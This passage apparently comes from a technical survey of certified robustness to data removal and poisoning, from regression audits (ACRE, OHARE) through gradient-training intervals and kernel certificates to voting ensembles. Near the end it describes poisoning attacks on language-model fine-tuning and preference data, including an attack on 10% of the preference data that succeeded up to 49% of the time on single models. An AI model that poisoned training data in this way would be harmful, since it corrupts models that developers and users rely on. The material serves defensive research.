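Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, gave up exactness to handle hundreds of variables. Their Algorithm for Certifying Robustness Efficiently (ACRE) computes upper and lower bounds on the worst-case effect of removing data. These bounds hold for any dataset, but they can be far apart.

ACRE first rescales the features so that the total curvature is 1 in every direction. If T is the set of removed observations, rᵢ the residual of observation i and xᵢ its feature vector, the coefficients change by

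(remaining curvature matrix)⁻¹ × Σ rᵢxᵢ, summed over T.

This is the formula for one variable with a matrix in place of the denominator. For the coefficient of interest, ACRE splits the change into the sum of the influence scores, which is the first-order term, and a higher-order correction for the lost curvature. Sorting finds the exact maximum of the first-order term, as in AMIP. The correction is at most

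P × Q / (1 − R).

P is the largest possible length of Σ rᵢxᵢ, the combined pull of the removed observations on all the coefficients. Q limits how much removing them changes the curvature matrix along the coefficient of interest, and R limits how much curvature the removal takes away in any direction. The bound is useful only when R is below 1, which guarantees that some curvature remains in every direction.

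Computing P, Q and R comes down to one question: given n vectors, how long can the sum of any k of them be? This question is itself hard, even if an answer within a constant factor would do, according to another conjecture in complexity theory. ACRE therefore settles for an upper bound:

1. Make a table of the inner products of every pair of vectors.
2. In each row, add up the k largest entries.
3. Add up the k largest row totals and take the square root.

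The squared length of a sum of k vectors is the sum of k × k entries in this table, so the procedure can't underestimate it. The result may be too large, because the procedure can pick different columns for different rows.

Both sources of slack appear in the four-point example. For one removal, the first-order term is 0.051 and the correction is at most 0.615. The total of 0.667 matches the one from the two sorted lists. For two removals, the scores are 0, 2, −1 and −1, and no two add up to more than 2 in absolute value. In ACRE's table, the two largest entries in the row for the 2 come from the 2 and the 0 and add up to 4. The two largest in the row for a −1 come from the two −1s and add up to 2. The bound on the sum of the scores is therefore √(4 + 2), or about 2.45, and ACRE's bound on the fall in the slope is 1.21, while the true maximum is 1.

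ACRE does much better when no single observation dominates. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that its two limits nearly coincide if the data follow a linear trend with normally distributed noise and extreme feature values are rare. For n observations and d variables, this holds for up to about n/√d or n²/d² removals, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 observations and 100 variables, that is about 1,000 removals.

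In simulations of 1,000 observations, *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* compared ACRE's upper limit with a theoretical lower bound on the worst case. With one variable and up to 5% of the data removed, the upper limit was at most 1.3 times the lower bound. With 200 variables, the upper limit was already quite loose when about 3% of the data was removed.

### Handling categories

Economic data often include categories such as countries, and each country gets its own column of zeros and ones. Removing every observation from one country leaves only zeros in its column, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and ACRE's bound becomes infinite. That country's coefficient is then undefined, but the coefficient of interest may barely change.

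A second algorithm, OHARE, removes these columns before it starts. It subtracts each category's average from the features and outcomes of its members, which leaves the coefficient of interest unchanged. Removing an observation now has a direct effect, through its own score and curvature, and an indirect one, because it changes the category average and so shifts the values of the members that remain. For each category, the indirect effect adds

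(sum of removed residuals) × (sum of removed feature values) / (number of members left)

to the removed score, and a similar term to the lost curvature.

The four patients form a single category, with the treatment as the feature. After subtracting the average, the treated patient who scored 6 has a feature value of 1/2 and a residual of 2. The direct score is therefore 1/2 × 2 = 1, and removing the patient directly loses 1/4 of the total curvature of 1. The indirect effect adds (2 × 1/2)/3 = 1/3 to the score and (1/2 × 1/2)/3 = 1/12 to the lost curvature, which leaves a curvature of 1 − 1/4 − 1/12 = 2/3. The estimated effect therefore falls by (4/3)/(2/3) = 2, which is the true answer. Leaving out the indirect terms gives 1/(3/4) ≈ 1.33, which is the answer when the residualised inputs are held fixed.

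To obtain a certificate, OHARE bounds the direct and indirect effects within each category for every possible number of removals. It then uses dynamic programming, adding one category at a time, to find the most damaging way to divide k removals among the categories.

### Results for published studies

Rubinstein and Hopkins applied OHARE to 14 regressions from three studies. The Nightlights study compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. The cash-transfer study measured how a Mexican aid programme affected spending by the poor households that received the money and by their neighbours. The Oregon study used a lottery for public health insurance to estimate the effect of coverage on health.

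The table sets OHARE's lower bounds on the minimum removal count beside the sizes of the witnesses that AMIP and greedy search found.

| Regression | Observations | Set found by AMIP | Set found by greedy search | Lower bound from OHARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor, second period | 3,769 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
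| Cash transfers, non-poor, third period | 4,191 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Cash transfers, poor, first period | 10,781 | 225 | 224 | 119 |
| Cash transfers, poor, second period | 9,489 | 321 | 314 | 126 |
| Cash transfers, poor, third period | 10,368 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon, days of good health | 21,881 | 72 | 72 | 21 |
| Oregon, self-reported health | 23,361 | 257 | 257 | 77 |

The figure of 29 for Nightlights is a lower bound. The proof shows that removing 28 or fewer observations cannot reverse the sign, but it doesn't determine whether removing 29 can. In the first cash-transfer regression, all three figures are 5, so the smallest set whose removal reverses the sign has exactly five observations.

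For Nightlights, the smallest removal that reverses the result is between 0.7% and 2.8% of the data. This range is wide, but earlier methods gave no useful lower bound for this 209-dimensional regression. ACRE on its own could certify only seven removals, because the data contain eight observations from Montenegro. The original study used AMIP's software and reported that a reversal would require removing at least 5% of the data, which the set of 110 observations disproves.

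In the seven Oregon regressions, the greedy set is 3.3 to 3.8 times as large as the lower bound. Each estimate is the lottery's effect on health divided by its effect on insurance coverage, both of which are regression coefficients. The ratio can change sign only if one of the coefficients does. The effect on coverage was robust, with certified minimums of 669 to 755 removals, so the less robust effect on health determined the overall result.

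The certificates for poor households apply only to regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins reran after replacing the amount of land with a logarithmic measure. With land measured on its original scale, about 50 of more than 10,000 households accounted for over 80% of the variation in land ownership, and the bound broke down after about 50 removals.

A low minimum removal count can also reflect extreme values or an original estimate that was weak. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* attributes the fragility of the cash-transfer results to extreme values. Removing five households reverses one of the regressions, and those households had an average consumption of 2,018 pesos, compared with 219 for the whole group. The original estimate in that regression was not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

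A common remedy for extreme outcomes is the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large residuals on the fit. With this loss, the sets that greedy search needed in the other two non-poor regressions grew from 21 to 124 observations and from 26 to 162, but the set for the fragile regression stayed at 5. The 110 observations removed from the Nightlights data came from only a few countries and years, so they were far from independent. The Huber loss increased the number needed there by more than half.

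The paper also proves that fragility of this kind is very unlikely when observations are independent, extreme values are rare and no direction has too little curvature. Under these conditions, as the dataset grows, removing a vanishing share of it changes the coefficients by a vanishing amount, whichever observations are removed. For a fixed share, such as 1%, the paper confirms that the change need not disappear with more data, as the AMIP had suggested.

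### Changed labels in linear classifiers

A certificate for a classifier can cover altered labels instead of missing observations. Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who can change only the training labels and wants a particular test case to receive a certain label. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test case the label the attacker wants.

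Suppose the training points lie on a line, with negative labels at 1, 2 and 3 and positive labels at 5, 6, 7 and 8. A linear classifier divides the line at one place. The attacker must change the labels of 5, 6 and 7 to make the classifier predict negative for the test point 7.5, so the robustness is 3.

For large datasets, finding this number exactly takes too long. Gupta and colleagues obtain a lower bound by splitting the data into small parts, solving each one exactly with an optimisation program and adding the results. In the example, the parts {1, 5, 7} and {2, 3, 6, 8} each need one change, which gives a lower bound of 2. The bound is too low because each part can use a different classifier. The first part's classifier puts the negative labels on the right, and the second part's puts them on the left.

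For an upper bound, they add many copies of the test case with the desired label and train a classifier on the enlarged dataset. If the classifier gives the test case that label, changing the labels of the original training points it misclassifies would be enough to produce that prediction.

These bounds were often far apart. On census data with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 and the upper bound averaged 2,542. The lower bound was zero for about 85% of test cases but above 500 for 5%. On handwritten digits, the averages were 0.03 and 10.8 out of 1,404 examples. For one image of a 0, changing two labels was enough to allow a classifier that read it as a 4.

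The definition covers any classifier that exists, including ones that training may not find. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels in their upper-bound sets and retrained, the test case received the desired label 33% of the time on the census data and 17% on the digits, compared with 97% or more on several text datasets. The lower bound is also limited, because it rules out only classifiers that fit every altered label, and ordinary training often produces one that misclassifies some of its training data. Such a classifier could give the attacker's label after fewer changes than the bound, so a certificate for a trained model has to account for the training procedure itself.

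## Certificates for networks trained by gradient descent

Certificates for linear regression are bounds on an exact formula for the effect of removing data, but neural networks have no such formula. A network's final parameters result from many gradient steps, and a change to the data at one step alters all the later ones. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proposed Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) to follow this process. AGT replaces each parameter with an interval guaranteed to contain its value for every permitted version of the training data.

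### Following training with intervals

AGT has four steps:

1. Choose a perturbation set, such as every version of the training data with at most n examples missing.
2. Give each parameter an interval of zero width at its usual starting value.
3. At each update, find limits on the gradient that hold for every permitted version of the data and for all parameter values in the current intervals. Use these limits to compute the next intervals.
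4. After the last update, find limits on the model's output over the final intervals. If the model makes the same prediction everywhere in them, no permitted change to the data can alter that prediction.

Suppose the marks are again 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, and at most one may be missing. Training starts at θ = 8, and each step subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from θ. The gradients for the five marks are initially 12, 10, 8, 6 and −6. Their average is largest without the −6, at 36/4 = 9, and smallest without the 12, at 18/4 = 4.5. After one update, θ is therefore between 8 − 0.9 = 7.1 and 8 − 0.45 = 7.55.

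The second update must allow for every value of θ between 7.1 and 7.55. The gradient for the mark of 2, for example, now lies between 10.2 and 11.1. Leaving out the 11 and taking the upper limit for each of the other marks gives an average gradient of at most 8.1. Leaving out the 2 and taking the lower limits gives an average of at least 2.7. The new lower limit on θ is the old one minus a tenth of the largest average gradient, 7.1 − 0.81 = 6.29, and the new upper limit is the old one minus a tenth of the smallest, 7.55 − 0.27 = 7.28. If training stops here and the pass mark is 10, every value in the interval gives a prediction of fail, so AGT has certified that prediction.

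The reason this works is a short theorem. Let J be any measure of harm, such as the number of test cases the model gets wrong. If a set Θ contains the trained parameters M(D′) for every D′ in the perturbation set T(D), then

max J(M(D′)) over D′ in T(D) ≤ max J(θ) over θ in Θ.

The parameters trained on the most harmful dataset lie in Θ, so the maximum on the right includes them. This requires the final intervals to contain the parameters trained on every permitted dataset, which Sosnin and colleagues prove by induction. The starting intervals contain the starting values. If the intervals before an update and the limits on the gradient are valid, then subtracting the largest possible step from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit gives valid intervals after the update.

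AGT passes intervals forwards through the network's layers to bound the output, then backwards to bound the gradient. Each operation has its own rule for computing intervals. For instance, if a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between −1 and 3, then a × b lies between −2 and 6. Training with AGT typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

A certificate that covers replacing examples, and not only removing them, requires a change to the training itself. A new example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite interval would contain every possible result. The developer therefore has to clip the gradients, limiting each entry to between −κ and κ. With κ = 12, the five gradients at θ = 8 stay as they are, and a replacement mark contributes between −12 and 12, however extreme it is. Replacing one mark therefore gives an average gradient between (10 + 8 + 6 − 6 − 12)/5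 = 1.2 and (12 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 12)/5 = 9.6, so the first update moves θ to between 7.04 and 7.88.

### Where the bounds become loose

After one update without one of the marks, the interval from 7.1 to 7.55 is exact, since removing the 11 gives 7.1 and removing the 2 gives 7.55. After two updates, the interval is 6.29 to 7.28, which is wider than the true range of 6.38 to 7.19. The lower limit of 6.29 combines a starting point of 7.1 with gradients computed at 7.55, and θ cannot have both values at once.

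This error compounds with each update. A real update brings two runs on the same marks a fifth closer together, because both move towards the same minimum. The interval calculation instead widens the existing interval by a fifth at each update and adds 0.45 for the missing mark. After 13 updates the interval is wider than the scale from 0 to 20, while the true range never exceeds 2.25 marks, however long training lasts.

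AGT's bounds loosen further when a model has more than one parameter, because AGT picks the worst examples for each parameter separately. Suppose three pupils have marks of (9, 3), (3, 9) and (3, 3) in maths and music, and a model with two parameters learns the average for each subject. Removing the first pupil lowers the maths average from 5 to 3 but raises the music average from 5 to 6. Removing the second pupil instead raises the maths average to 6 and lowers the music average to 3. AGT's intervals run from 3 to 6 for both subjects, so they allow both averages to be 3 at once, for a total of 6, although removing any one pupil leaves a total of at least 9.

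AGT also allows n changes in every batch, and the changes can differ each time an example is reused. With n = 5 and 100 batches, the calculation allows for up to 500 changed examples, but the certificate guarantees protection against only five, since an attacker might put all five in the same batch.

Interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers. Sosnin and colleagues therefore adapted CROWN, a method from research on altered inputs that bounds each layer with straight lines instead of fixed limits. CROWN gave tighter bounds for deeper networks, but interval bounds were sometimes tighter for wide, shallow ones. Both kinds of bounds are valid, so AGT can compute both and keep the tighter limits.

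### Intervals and exact optimisation compared

The alternative to intervals is to write the whole training run as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each example has a variable that is 1 if an attacker changes that example and 0 otherwise, and further variables show which neurons are active. Equations link each update to the next. A solver can then search for the largest and smallest value each parameter can reach, under the constraint that the attacker changes the same examples throughout the run.

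Sosnin and colleagues compared the two approaches on the half-moons dataset, a standard toy problem in which a classifier separates two interlocking crescents of points. The model was a support vector machine with 10 parameters, not a neural network, and was trained for 14 updates on 128 points. The attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the 10 final intervals. A linear relaxation is a simplified program that drops the whole-number requirement and replaces products of variables with linear bounds.

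| Method | Updates treated together | Total width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact program | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact program | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact program | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Most of the looseness came from treating the updates separately. Solving each update exactly, but passing only intervals on to the next one, reduced the width by less than half. Solving all 14 together reduced it by a factor of 22 and was much faster than solving them in groups of five.

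The dataset was small enough for the researchers to check the intervals by retraining with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn. For every parameter, one flip produced the upper limit and another produced the lower one, so the 10 intervals were exact. The researchers could still certify slightly fewer predictions than were actually safe, because the intervals treat the parameters as independent.

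For a single flip, then, 128 short training runs are enough, and no optimisation is needed. The exact program would be more useful with five flips, when there are about 265 million combinations to check. A problem of that size is close to the limit of what Sosnin and colleagues could solve in their later work. But even if the solver runs out of time, it still produces the most damaging attack it has found, which is a witness, and a proven bound on how much worse any attack could be.

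Solving the exact program can also reveal attacks that a person might not think of. On a diabetes progression dataset, an attacker trying to prevent a linear model from learning could shift 50 of the 320 training labels by a limited amount. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

The exact approach quickly becomes impractical for neural networks because it needs an integer variable for each neuron on each example in each update's batch. A network with 50 neurons that sees two million examples once would need 100 million integer variables.

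### Tests on larger problems

For larger problems, Sosnin and colleagues used only the interval version. In several of the tests they trained just part of a network.

| Task | Changes to the data | Part trained | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Small shifts in inputs or labels | Whole network, typically 50 neurons in one hidden layer | One pass, typically in batches of 10,000 |
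| Handwritten digits | Flipped labels | One linear layer on 32 features | Three updates on all 60,000 images |
| Retinal scans | Altered pixels, flipped labels | Final dense layers | Two passes in batches of 6,000 |
| Steering angles | Shifted labels | Final dense layers | Two passes in batches of 10,000 |
| Film reviews | Replaced reviews | Small network on GPT-2's output | Three updates on all the reviews |

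The electricity data have about two million records, and the certificate puts upper and lower limits on the network's squared error. The limits remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in each batch. Wider and deeper networks had looser limits. Larger batches tightened the limits, because a fixed number of altered examples then makes up a smaller share of each update. A higher learning rate made the network learn faster but also loosened the limits faster.

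Sosnin and colleagues also tried simple attacks on the electricity network. In one, they altered 2,000 examples per batch to push chosen parameters in a given direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the original run and well inside the certified intervals. The true worst case lies somewhere between the poisoned runs and the interval bounds. A better attack might have moved the parameters further, so we can't tell from the gap how loose the intervals are.

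Tasks with many classes are harder for AGT because its bounds on the usual loss are particularly loose there. For the digits, the researchers first compressed each image to 32 numbers with a method that ignores the labels, so flipped labels could not affect this step. They then trained only a linear layer. AGT took a few seconds, but an existing method that trains an ensemble of 3,000 models gave stronger certificates in every setting.

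The experiment on retinal scans is closer to how someone might use such a certificate. The researchers first trained a small convolutional network to separate healthy from diseased eyes, leaving out scans that showed drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina. They then fine-tuned the final layers on batches that were half drusen scans, assuming that an attacker had tampered with those scans. The network's accuracy before fine-tuning is a natural benchmark, because a hospital could achieve it without using the suspect scans.

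The certified accuracy stayed above this benchmark until about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in each batch could be mislabeled. When the attacker altered pixels instead, it fell below the benchmark once about 500 scans could change by more than 0.02 per pixel. The certificate was much weaker when the attacker could also alter the images at test time. Changes of only 0.009 per pixel then brought the certified accuracy below 50%, even with clean training data.

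The steering network, PilotNet, predicts a car's steering wheel angle from a camera image. The researchers trained it on five videos and fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, but the certified limit on the error rose with the number of labels an attacker could shift, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of the shift.

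The experiment on film reviews tested privacy. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding enough random noise to a model's answers to hide the effect of any one person's data. The standard method assumes that one person could change any answer completely. If AGT proves that n replacements cannot change an answer, the noise can come from a different distribution, whose scale is 6e^(−βn) times the standard one, where β depends on the level of privacy. If β is 1/3 and n is 15, for example, the scale is about 1/25 of the standard one. With these certificates, the model kept nearly its full accuracy at privacy levels up to ten times as strict as the standard method allowed.

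### One training recipe

AGT's intervals hold only for a fixed starting point, order of examples and set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Changing any of these can move the parameters outside the intervals, even if the data are unchanged. For the five marks, two updates from θ = 8 gave an interval from 6.29 to 7.28, but two ordinary updates from θ = 0 end at 1.8, which is outside that interval.

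Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a model online after deletion requests, as long as AGT has certified that that many removals wouldn't change its answers. But the certificate only covers retraining from the same starting parameters on the remaining examples in the same order. It doesn't cover a model retrained on reshuffled data or with a new random seed.

An attacker might also influence the hyperparameters indirectly. If developers choose the learning rate by trying several on poisoned data, the poison can change their choice, but AGT assumes this choice is fixed.

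To relax these assumptions, AGT could pick the worst examples from the whole dataset at each update instead of from the current batch, which would cover every possible order. It could also start with wide intervals to cover many starting points. Both changes would widen the final intervals, and their width is already the method's main weakness.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) avoid following the individual updates by using a mathematical result about networks with infinitely wide layers. In these networks, each parameter moves so little during training that the network behaves like a much simpler model, which compares new inputs with the training examples.

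The comparison uses the neural tangent kernel, Q. For two inputs, Q is the product of the network's gradients at each of them, averaged over random starting parameters. It is large when a training step on one input would also strongly affect the output for the other. An infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel. For a test input t, the prediction is the sign of

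α₁y₁Q(t, x₁) + … + αₙyₙQ(t, xₙ).

Each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and training chooses the weights αᵢ, which lie between 0 and a constant C.

Flipping labels changes the weights, because the machine trains on the new labels, but it does not change Q, which depends only on the inputs and the design of the network. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace this training with the equations that its solution must satisfy. This gives a mixed-integer program with no approximations, so it finds the exact worst case. An earlier paper, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), used the same kernel for altered inputs, but its certificates were not exact.

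The program grows with the number of labels, so the researchers applied it to networks that classify the nodes of a graph when only a few nodes have labels. In a well-known graph of friendships in a karate club, flipping a single label could reduce a network's accuracy by 50%.

They also computed collective certificates, which assume that the attacker uses the same flips against every test case. A certificate for a single test case lets the attacker choose flips for that case alone, but a real attacker usually can't do this because developers tend to train a model only once. For most of the network designs, the exact collective results plateaued over a middle range of attack sizes, where extra flips did little damage.

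Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made the approach much faster in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They prove that if C is small enough, every weight αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote in which each training example counts according to its similarity to the test input.

Suppose five examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 1 and −2 to the winning side, a total of 9. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the 4 leaves a total of 1, and flipping a 3 as well leaves −5. The smallest number of flips that changes the prediction is therefore 2. In this model the effects of the flips add up exactly, so examples cannot mask one another as they do when an analyst removes data, and ranking the examples by their individual effects is enough to certify that 2 is the minimum.

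This made it possible to certify models trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 10 classes. Some correct predictions provably stayed correct even if 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training set, were flipped. AGT certified much less on the same data, although it bounded a different, finite model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that AGT's intervals can become vacuous within a few updates when there are many classes.

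The certified model was close to a linear classifier. A separate, frozen network, trained without labels, first turned each photograph into a list of features. The infinitely wide network on top had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so its kernel was essentially the inner product of two lists of features. A small C also stops the model from fitting the labels closely, which can reduce its accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the model remained competitive.

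A network trained with squared loss corresponds to a different kernel method, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels for any amount of regularisation. Sorting works there too, but the weights depend on the similarity of every pair of training examples. For CIFAR-10, the table of similarities has 2.5 billion entries. When they didn't split up the data, the researchers therefore used this version only to tell handwritten 1s from 7s.

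### The gap to a real network

The kernel certificates are exact for the support vector machine and for the infinitely wide network it represents. They don't depend on a random seed or an order of examples, but nobody can train an infinitely wide network. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the difference in output is, with high probability, at most a constant times

ln w / √w.

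This limit shrinks slowly as the network gets wider, from about 0.46 for 100 neurons to about 0.09 for 10,000.

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe their certificate as incomplete for a network that is not wide enough. The gap between the network's output and the support vector machine's can also make the certificate unsound. Suppose the worst permitted flips leave the support vector machine's output at 0.05, still on the correct side of zero. If the real network's output can differ from that by 0.09, the same flips might change its prediction. A proof for the real network would need a margin larger than the gap and a known value for the constant.

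AGT has no such gap, because it bounds the finite network the developer actually trains. But the networks tested were small, with at most a few hundred thousand parameters, and the researchers trained the larger ones only in part.

The largest model in any of the tests is GPT-2, a language model with about 124 million parameters in the version used for the film reviews. It stayed frozen, and the certificate covers only the network trained on its output, which has about 77,000 parameters and was trained for three updates. Even the small language model on whose full training run MAGIC failed was about a thousand times as large as this network and was trained for about ten thousand times as many updates.

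## Guarantees that come from changing the training procedure

The certificates described so far take the training procedure as given and bound how far changed data could move the result. For neural networks, this has worked only for small models and short training runs. Developers who can choose the procedure may prefer one whose result is easier to bound, such as training many models on separate pieces of the data and letting them vote, or adding random noise. The guarantee then covers the voting or noisy model, not the single model they would otherwise have trained on all the data.

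### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and output the class with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, this number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. It depends only on the example, so adding or deleting one example never moves another to a different part. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seeds, so a part with the same contents always produces the same classifier. Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes at most one vote.

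Suppose 3,000 classifiers vote on a test image, with 2,000 votes for class A, 900 for class B and 100 for other classes. A leads B by 1,100 votes. An attacker who can change one vote does the most damage by moving it from A to B, which cuts the lead by 2. After m insertions or deletions, the lead is at least 1,100 − 2m, which is positive up to m = 549. At m = 550, the two classes can tie with 1,450 votes each.

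Levine and Feizi's method breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. If A comes first, the certificate covers 550 changes, and if B comes first, it covers 549. In general, the certificate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the rival comes first in the list and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest result counts.

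Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new example may belong to a different part from the old one, and then two votes can change. A certificate for 550 changes therefore covers only 275 replacements. For attackers who can alter only labels, Levine and Feizi assign images to parts by their position in a sorted list that ignores the labels. A flipped label then affects only one part, so the same lead in votes covers 550 flips. The images are trustworthy in this setting, so all the classifiers can share features learned from the whole unlabelled collection.

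The proof assumes that one changed example lets the attacker control the affected classifier's vote, so it holds for any kind of network and any length of training. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers attackers who add a trigger pattern to the test image, as long as the trigger works only when the training data is poisoned.

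### What the vote costs

Even a unanimous vote of k classifiers can certify at most k/2 changes. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each classifier with less data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Type of change | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
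|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Insertions or deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | Insertions or deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Insertions or deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Insertions or deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Flipped labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
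| CIFAR-10 photographs | Flipped labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

When the training set is split into 3,000 parts, each classifier sees about 20 digits and is right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. The method works less well on photographs, where going from 50 parts to 250 made the ensemble less accurate and less robust to insertions and deletions. Having the classifiers share features largely solves this problem, but only if the images are trustworthy.

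On the digits, the ensemble gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels than Abstract Gradient Training did, but it required far more computing. Sosnin and colleagues estimated that the 3,000-model ensemble takes about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training's intervals, and uses 3,000 times the memory of ordinary training. Levine and Feizi's own timings for flipped labels imply about 8 hours, plus the time to learn the shared features. Developers can train the classifiers in parallel, but every prediction requires running all 3,000.

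It may be impossible to do much better in general. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n, and no more. An ensemble with n examples in each part has N/n parts and can withstand at most half that many poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, partition ensembles that use the most data-efficient learner are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, though the constant might still be improved.

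### Sharper counts of the same votes

When a classifier votes for neither of the top two classes, a simple count leaves out which of the two it prefers. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every classifier chooses between those two. In the example above, suppose the 100 classifiers that voted for other classes split 80 to 20 in favour of A. A's lead grows from 1,100 to 1,160, so closing it takes 580 changed votes instead of 550.

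An attacker could also interfere with the first round, for example by getting a different rival into the run-off, so the certificate is the smaller of the limits for the two rounds. On digits, photographs and traffic signs, the run-off raised the share of correct and certified predictions by a maximum of 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In some cases, a run-off between classifiers trained on separate parts of the data also did better than an earlier scheme with overlapping parts, which took about 32 times as much training.

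Another improvement is to calculate how many label flips it would take to change each vote. Suppose seven classifiers vote 5 to 2 for class A. An attacker has to change two votes, so the usual certificate covers one flipped label. But if the five votes for A would take 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 3 + 4 = 7 flips, and the prediction is safe against six. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for any number of classes by treating the attacker's choice as a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the best set of items within a fixed limit.

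They found that splitting the data less can give stronger guarantees. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 10 parts certified a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for one with 1,000 parts. On handwritten digits, an ensemble with 12 parts certified 356 flips, compared with 82 for one with 1,200. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, a single model still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

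These results come from strongly regularised models, which are already robust. When regularisation was very weak, strengthening it slightly led to a pattern in which more parts helped. The figures also rely on the previous section's exact certificates for infinitely wide networks, so they do not automatically carry over to networks that people can train.

### Language models that vote

Language models produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses an ensemble of models that vote on each token. All of the models continue from the winning token, so a passage is as robust as its least robust token.

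Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that an attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply, with 12 votes for "Sorry", 7 for "I" and 1 for "Sure". An attacker can make "I" win by changing three votes, but has to change seven to make the harmful opening, "Sure", win, because it must overtake both of the other tokens.

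In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble issue a different valid tool call. The highest possible number with 500 models is 250, so almost all of the models must have agreed on that request.

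A certified tool call can still be wrong. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples. In both cases the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, because poison in the original model's training data would affect every copy.

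The guarantees were much weaker for longer replies. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on human preferences between chatbot responses. With a simple vote, an average of about six tokens at the start of a reply were stable if an attacker could change one training example, and at most half a token if the attacker could change nine. Validity certificates, which rule out a specified unsafe reply, held for longer, averaging 20 to 25 tokens with one change and eight or nine tokens with nine changes.

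They also attacked these ensembles by manipulating 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models but less than 6% of the time on the ensembles. These rates apply only to the attack tested. No certificate covers them, because 20 votes can withstand at most nine changed examples.

Splitting the data also works poorly when there are only a few labelled examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method for adapting pretrained models in that setting. On a standard set of photographs with three poisoned examples, the method's certified accuracy was 96%, compared with about 60% for a partition ensemble.

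### Averaging over noisy labels

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the training data instead of splitting it. Suppose there are two classes, and developers flip each training label with probability 0.4 before training a model. They repeat the whole training run many times with fresh noise, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common answer among the resulting models.

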